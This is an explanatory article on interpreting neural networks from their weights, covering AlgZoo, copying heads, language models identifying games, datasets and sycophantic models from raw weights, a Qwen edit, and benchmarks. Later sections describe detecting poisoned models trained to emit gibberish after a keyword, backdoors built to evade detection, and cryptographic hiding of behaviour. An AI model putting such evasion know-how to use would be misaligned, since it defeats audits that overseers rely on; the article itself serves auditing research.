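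The network keeps grids of activations with one number for each square of the board. Some grids each stand for a direction, and a high number on a square means a plan to move in that direction from there. Small grids of weights then extend each path from square to square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If two paths compete, the one with stronger activations survives.

These weights are readable for much the same reason as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, because both ends of the connection have a clear meaning and the network applies the same grid of weights at every position. Recurrence makes them easier to read here, since extending the path by one square is useful on every pass. However, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as only partly reverse-engineered. The board's layout also gives the network's activations labels that the residual stream of a language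 model lacks.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, set a stricter standard with AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Some of the recurrent networks read a list of numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second largest. The centre wants an explanation good enough to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by running it on random lists.

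When the organisation released the collection in January 2026, the largest network it considered more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. This network takes lists of three numbers and has four units, with 16 recurrent weights, four input weights and 12 output weights. The organisation's researchers had also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters, but did not fully understand it. That network has 16 units, takes lists of ten numbers and is right about 95 per cent of the time. Each unit applies a ReLU at each of ten steps, so processing one list involves 160 ReLU operations, each of which either passes a signal on or blocks it. All of them depend on the same 272 input and recurrent weights.

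## Reading a network's weights without running it

Researchers who study AlgoZoo can run its networks on as many lists as they like while they look for an explanation. In a stricter version of the task, the reader gets the network's parameters and a description of how they fit together, and has to work out what the network does without running it on any input.

Reading the weights without running the model matters most for auditing. A tester who runs a model learns only how it responds to the inputs tried, so thousands of tests may miss a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. The weights that produce that behaviour are in the file even if no one tries the phrase.

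Working out what a network does from its weights is a loosely defined task. It may mean finding which attention head copies earlier words, which game the network learned to play, or how it would label a certain photograph, and these differ greatly in difficulty. Studying the weights also overlaps with running the network, since both can involve multiplying a token's embedding by the next matrix.

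### Multiplying matrices together

One direct method projects weights onto the vocabulary. In the small transformer that completes ACETYLCHOLINE, multiplying a neuron's 256 outgoing weights by the unembedding matrix gives 4,096 scores, one for each token. The scores indicate which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. They are virtual weights, so even the largest may have little effect on the model's predictions. In a deeper model, they also leave out what later layers do with the neuron's output.

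The same method works for an attention head, whose virtual weights from attended tokens to logits form a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers. If the largest numbers are on the diagonal, the head copies, meaning that attending to a token makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

Copying can be visible in a head's weights even without reference to the vocabulary. Suppose the product of a head's value and output matrices turns (1, 0) into (0.8, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, −0.5). The head writes the first direction back with the same sign and reverses the second. The factors 0.8 and −0.5 are the product's eigenvalues, and a head whose eigenvalues are mostly positive tends to copy. Changing the coordinates of the residual stream doesn't change the eigenvalues.

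Language models can now do this kind of analysis. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra three small models that predict text one character at a time, with the embedding and unembedding removed. Astra could calculate in Python but couldn't run the models. In all three, it listed exactly the heads that copy earlier text. It used the method that Elhage and colleagues had published, which the prompt didn't mention.

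In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on three new models of the same kind. Each had one strong copying head, and Claude named it in all 15 runs. A copying head depends on an earlier head that records the previous token in each token's stream. The copying head finds a place where that record matches the current token and copies what is there. To find such a pair, Claude multiplied the matrices of earlier and later heads together and compared the results with those for random matrices. In one model it missed the strongest of the earlier heads because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer.

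These products show how the parts of a network connect, but they show much less about what kind of text it learned from. In the same 15 runs, Claude always answered that the model had learned from English text, although one of the three models had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters.

### What labelled inputs give away

Takehi and colleagues use the term "weight-space programming" for a language model's reading, repairing and writing of weights. Their best-known reading test used four networks that had each learned to play a simple video game on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra received each network's 17,253 parameters as text and, without tools, correctly identified the games as Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Kundu asked the same kinds of question about different networks, so the columns below are more a comparison of the two studies than of the two readers.

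| Question | Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Kundu, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which game does the network play? | 4 of 4 | 14 of 20 |
| Which shape does an image generator draw? | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 |
| Which language did the model learn from? | 6 of 6 | 5 of 15 |
| Which of two language models is sycophantic? | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

Astra got a good deal of help from the prompt for the game networks, which described the inputs as five copies of the grid, including one each for the agent, moving objects and obstacles. That makes 500 inputs, each with 32 weights leading into the first layer, so 16,000 of the 17,253 parameters connect directly to a labelled square.

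In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned these weights into a picture with three lines of Python. For each input, the code squares the 32 weights, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. In the Breakout network, the agent's copy of the grid has its largest values along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. Goedecke thinks a person could name at least three of the games from such pictures.

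*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the pattern comes from training. If no object ever appears on a square, that input is always zero, so the slope of the loss for its weights is also zero and the weights keep their small starting values. The first layer is therefore close to a record of where objects appeared during training, which is unusually direct evidence of stored information in a trained network.

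A record of positions leaves out most of a game's rules. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London trained new networks on three games of their own. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to moles that pop up in nine holes and hits them with the action that does nothing in other games. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. For a less trained network that used only six of the holes, it found exactly those six. But it reported that the agent collected moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout well but did not identify the shooting, and called the game Frogger.

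The inputs to Kundu's game networks were the 128 unlabelled bytes of an Atari console's memory. Claude first found the bytes with unusually large weights, which counts as reading the network. It then recalled from published lists what those bytes hold in particular games. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but remembered no list that matched them, and it got the game wrong every time.

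Less capable models can do some of this. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports success with a model small enough to run on a laptop. Goworek and colleagues repeated the test, and that model was right in 50 of 132 runs with the original weights and 17 of 116 with weights they had shuffled.

### Familiar names for unfamiliar networks

Shuffling the weights also reduced Astra and Claude to guessing, so their correct answers must have depended on the weights. It is harder to tell how much of an answer came from the weights rather than from Astra's or Claude's prior knowledge.

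In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of a trained classifier as text, with no tools, and named CIFAR-10 as the dataset with 90 per cent confidence. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. The evidence Claude cited was present in the weights, where seven hidden units had weights of one sign to the four vehicle outputs and of the opposite sign to the six animal outputs.

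Ahmed then reordered the network's outputs. Its accuracy stayed at 82 per cent, but the four vehicle classes moved from positions 0, 1, 8 and 9 to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group in its new place, but it named the classes by CIFAR-10's usual order and was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For example, it misidentified automobile and truck as deer and horse.

The weights don't contain the names of the outputs, but a reader could still have traced each output back through the network to see what kind of picture most increased it. Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle ones. However, the test was run only once, and following about 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader.

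Another of Ahmed's networks classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Claude noticed that a "dark green" feature favoured output 4, which represented trees, but wrongly concluded that the network had learned from animal photographs and that output 4 meant "frog".

Claude made similar mistakes in Kundu's replication. Four networks had learned simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and Kundu had added unused inputs and outputs to give them all the same shape. In 47 of 56 runs, Claude named a benchmark that happened to have that shape. In the second version of the test, Claude was right in all seven runs where it noticed the unused inputs and wrong in all 21 where it didn't. In one correct answer, it reasoned that an unused input gets no gradient, so its weights should still be at exact right angles to those of the other unused inputs, as the training program had initialized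 them.

### Choosing between two language models

A sycophantic model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a language model with 270 million parameters, was sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could also see where the models' attention heads attended in texts that Astra wrote, it chose correctly for all three pairs. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

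Kundu trained three new pairs of models, and Claude picked the sycophant from the weights alone in all six runs. Claude had the vocabulary and the embedding shared by the two models in each pair, so it could compute which tokens each attention head copies. It isn't clear whether Astra had the same information. Half of the training questions were multiple choice and included an answer suggested by the user. Claude reasoned that a sycophant has to find the suggested letter and repeat it, so it looked for heads that copy the answer labels more strongly than random tokens. One model in each pair had much stronger label-copying heads in its late layers.

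This is the best evidence so far that someone can identify a language model's behaviour from its weights, but it is limited. Claude named the same head in both runs on each pair, so the result is closer to three out of three than to six out of six. The training also made this kind of sycophancy unusually easy to see, because it consisted largely of copying a label. The heads that Claude named from the weights didn't attend to the user's suggestion strongly enough to pass Kundu's test, whereas the different heads it named when it could see attention patterns did pass.

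Goworek and colleagues tried a harder audit. They trained language models with 190 million parameters, some on harmful examples that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra had to pick the poisoned model out of a pair, and it could open the weight files but couldn't run any code. When the harmful examples had been present throughout training, it was right in all 10 runs. When they came only at the end, it was right in 7 out of 10, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

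Astra's evidence in the first case was that training had clearly changed the embeddings of a few rare tokens in one model but not in the other. Those tokens probably came from the gibberish, not the keyword. Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour. An auditor with only one file would also have no clean model to compare it with.

### An edit that relied on running the model

The most widely quoted result in Takehi and colleagues' post is an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. For this experiment Astra had Python and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of texts or practice problems, so the result does not show that Astra could read the weights of a real language model without running it.

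Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects to presenting such different methods as one ability. By his count, only three of the experiments worked from raw numbers alone, on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a real language model used Python.

From the published logs, Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs how the edit worked. Qwen often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of room, and Astra set out to stop these loops:

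1. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one piece of productive reasoning and one version that went in circles.
2. It ran Qwen on all eight and subtracted the average residual stream vector of the productive texts from that of the looping ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction u.
3. In each of two MLPs, it chose the 64 neurons that wrote most strongly along u in looping text, and replaced each one's outgoing weights w with w − 6(u·w)u.

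A neuron that used to add 1 in the direction u now adds −5, which pushes the model out of a loop. Each neuron has 1,024 outgoing weights, so the edit changes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent. The edit reduced looping, which had been an obstacle, but added no mathematical ability. Astra couldn't improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

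Since u came from activations, the edit depended on observing the model as it ran. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, a known technique that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction. Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the right neurons and amounts with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that took about a minute to solve. The resulting edit, which used Astra's direction, changed 16,291 weights and scored 51.7 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for Astra's edit in the same tests.

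None of these critics denies that the edit works. Kundu's replication also worked, but it raises a different doubt. Claude brought the same model from 6.7 per cent to between 51 and 58 per cent without touching any internal loop direction. It rescaled the last normalization step, which has much the same effect as raising the temperature, and adjusted the logits of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Changing either of two quite different sets of weights could therefore fix the same fault. As with edits to facts, a successful edit doesn't show that the fault lay in the edited weights.

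### Constructed weights and learned weights

Weights are much easier to read when someone has written them to a plan, as with the networks that Tracr compiles. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to write a Breakout network using only the game's rules and source code, and this network played far better than their trained ones. Goworek and colleagues then had Astra and Claude separately translate an Astra-written network back into Python without running the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

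Astra had set only about 4 per cent of that network's weights, many of them to values so large that the units acted as on-off switches. Training sets nearly all of a network's weights, typically to around 0.08 in these games. Writing weights works less well when no short program can do the task. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 per cent, and training a network of the same design gives 97 per cent.

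*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) measured the difference with WEBench, a set of 210 tasks on small networks. Some tasks involve answering a question about a network, while others involve repairing, merging or creating networks. Astra could write programs and run each network up to 50 times, but it couldn't train anything. In nearly half of its successes, it didn't run any network.

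| What determines the correct answer | All tasks passed | Reading tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 40 of 40 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | 20 of 20 |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra didn't have | 514 of 742 | 65 of 126 |

Astra used exact methods to find how many steps each output of a recurrent network with six counters takes to repeat. The answer could be more than 10¹³, while a single run covered only 1,024 steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined the conditions using the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a step number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8, 23, 38 and so on. Astra solved all 20 of these problems without running the networks. Each counter had a rule that held at every step, whereas loops make most trained recurrent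 networks hard to follow.

Trained networks can also contain more information about their training data than one might expect. In another task, Astra had to adapt a classifier of pet photographs to images with some colour values missing, without seeing any photographs. One layer of the classifier stored the variance of each of 96 filters' outputs over the training photographs. Each variance gives one linear equation about how the colours of neighbouring pixels vary together. Astra solved these equations, used the solution to estimate the missing colour values, and passed the task in 49 of 50 attempts.

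Astra's failures often came from an unchecked assumption. In one task, it had to rewrite a classifier's last layer so that two similar breeds counted as one class, and it gave the new class roughly or exactly the average of the two breeds' weights. Suppose the weights are (2, 0) for one breed, (0, 2) for the other and (1.2, 0) for some third class. A photograph of the first breed with features (3, 0) scores 6 for its own breed. With the average weights, (1, 1), it scores only 3, and the third class wins with 3.6. Taking the larger of each pair of weights gives (2, 2) and restores the score of 6. All ten of Astra's answers failed, while the larger-weight rule works on eight of the ten networks.

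The missing data made these tasks harder, but not impossible. Astra had passed 13 of the 30 problems, which were chosen because it had done badly on them. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29. Of the 15 problems that depended on unseen photographs, Astra passed one and its successor passed 14. Choosing Astra's worst problems exaggerates the gap, but can hardly explain all of it.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a failure only if they had shown that a permitted method could solve the problem. Counting the other failures would lower Astra's overall pass rate from 83 to 76 per cent. None of the networks was a large language model, and the trained ones had at most about 400,000 parameters. *WeightBench* (2026), another benchmark, reports that language models still can't make precise repairs to larger models without serious side effects.

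### Training a reader

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters specifically to read weights, whereas Astra and Claude are general-purpose models. It read one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. A small added layer converted each row of a weight matrix into a vector that the model could process like a token.

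The weight-reading model was first trained to predict a network's output for a given input. When it had to compute an MLP's output in one step, its accuracy stalled at 45 per cent, which it could reach by ignoring the MLP's weights. When it did one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code handled the nonlinear steps, accuracy rose to 99 per cent on networks it had never seen. But this method effectively runs the network, with more compute than running it directly, and works on only one input at a time.

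In the second experiment, they trained a reader to answer questions such as whether a network had dead neurons, using networks with ten kinds of harmless defect. They then tested it on networks with backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger), which were absent from its training. In the main test, the reader gave a network with a backdoor a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With four kinds of backdoor, including some designed to avoid detection, the figure was 81 per cent. A simple formula did slightly better than the reader on the kind of backdoor it suited but fell below 50 per cent on another, while the reader stayed between 74 and 89 per cent on all four.

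The 81 per cent fell to 73 when the starting point was the reader that had learned to simulate networks. Simulating a network and spotting something odd in its weights seem to be largely different skills.

The false alarms would be a problem in practice. At the setting that caught 94 per cent of the backdoors in the main test, the reader also flagged 20 per cent of the clean networks. If 10 networks in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones. Kabra and colleagues also expect the method to become too computationally demanding beyond a few million parameters unless someone finds a way to compress the weights.

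### Limits in principle

Better readers will probably overcome some of these failures, but no reader can expect to answer every question about every network quickly. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network's output can reach a given number when every input value is between 0 and 1. A proposed input is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly for every network, and a method that did would also quickly solve many other hard problems.

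The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has 100 conditions, such as "x or y or z", and asks whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) meets them all. The network can be built in three steps:

1. For each condition, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z). This is 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For "not x", put 1 − x in place of x.
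2. For each variable, compute x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive anywhere in between.
3. Add up the results of step 1 and subtract those of step 2.

Every weight in this network is a small whole number with an obvious purpose. The output can't exceed 100, and it reaches that only if the inputs solve the puzzle. Someone who understood every weight still might not be able to tell whether the output ever reaches 100.

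Trying every case soon becomes impractical. The 160 ReLU operations in the AlgoZoo network with 432 parameters have up to 2¹⁶⁰ on-off combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Many of these can't occur, and someone reading the weights may find a shortcut. In WEBench, for example, Astra proved the exact maximum output of a six-layer ReLU network. NP-completeness means only that no known shortcut works quickly for every network, and it limits testers who run the network just as much. Cryptography can also, in principle, hide a behaviour so well that no efficient method can elicit it.

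Unlimited computing power would not recover information that the file lacks. A file that contains only a slope of 200 and an intercept doesn't record that the input is floor area or that the output is in dollars. The same two numbers could describe the cost of shipping by weight. A reader may be able to guess the subject of a larger network, because few things would produce exactly its pattern of weights. But the guess also relies on knowledge of the world, and a reader who didn't know that a classifier was built for satellite images could mistake a feature that detects green for one that detects frogs.

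How well a network performs also depends on the inputs it receives. Suppose a pet classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of pugs and 60 per cent of beagles. Its accuracy is 77.5 per cent on equal numbers of each, but 91.5 per cent if nine dogs in ten are pugs and the rest are beagles. The weights may contain traces of the proportions in the training photographs, but not of the proportions in future photographs.
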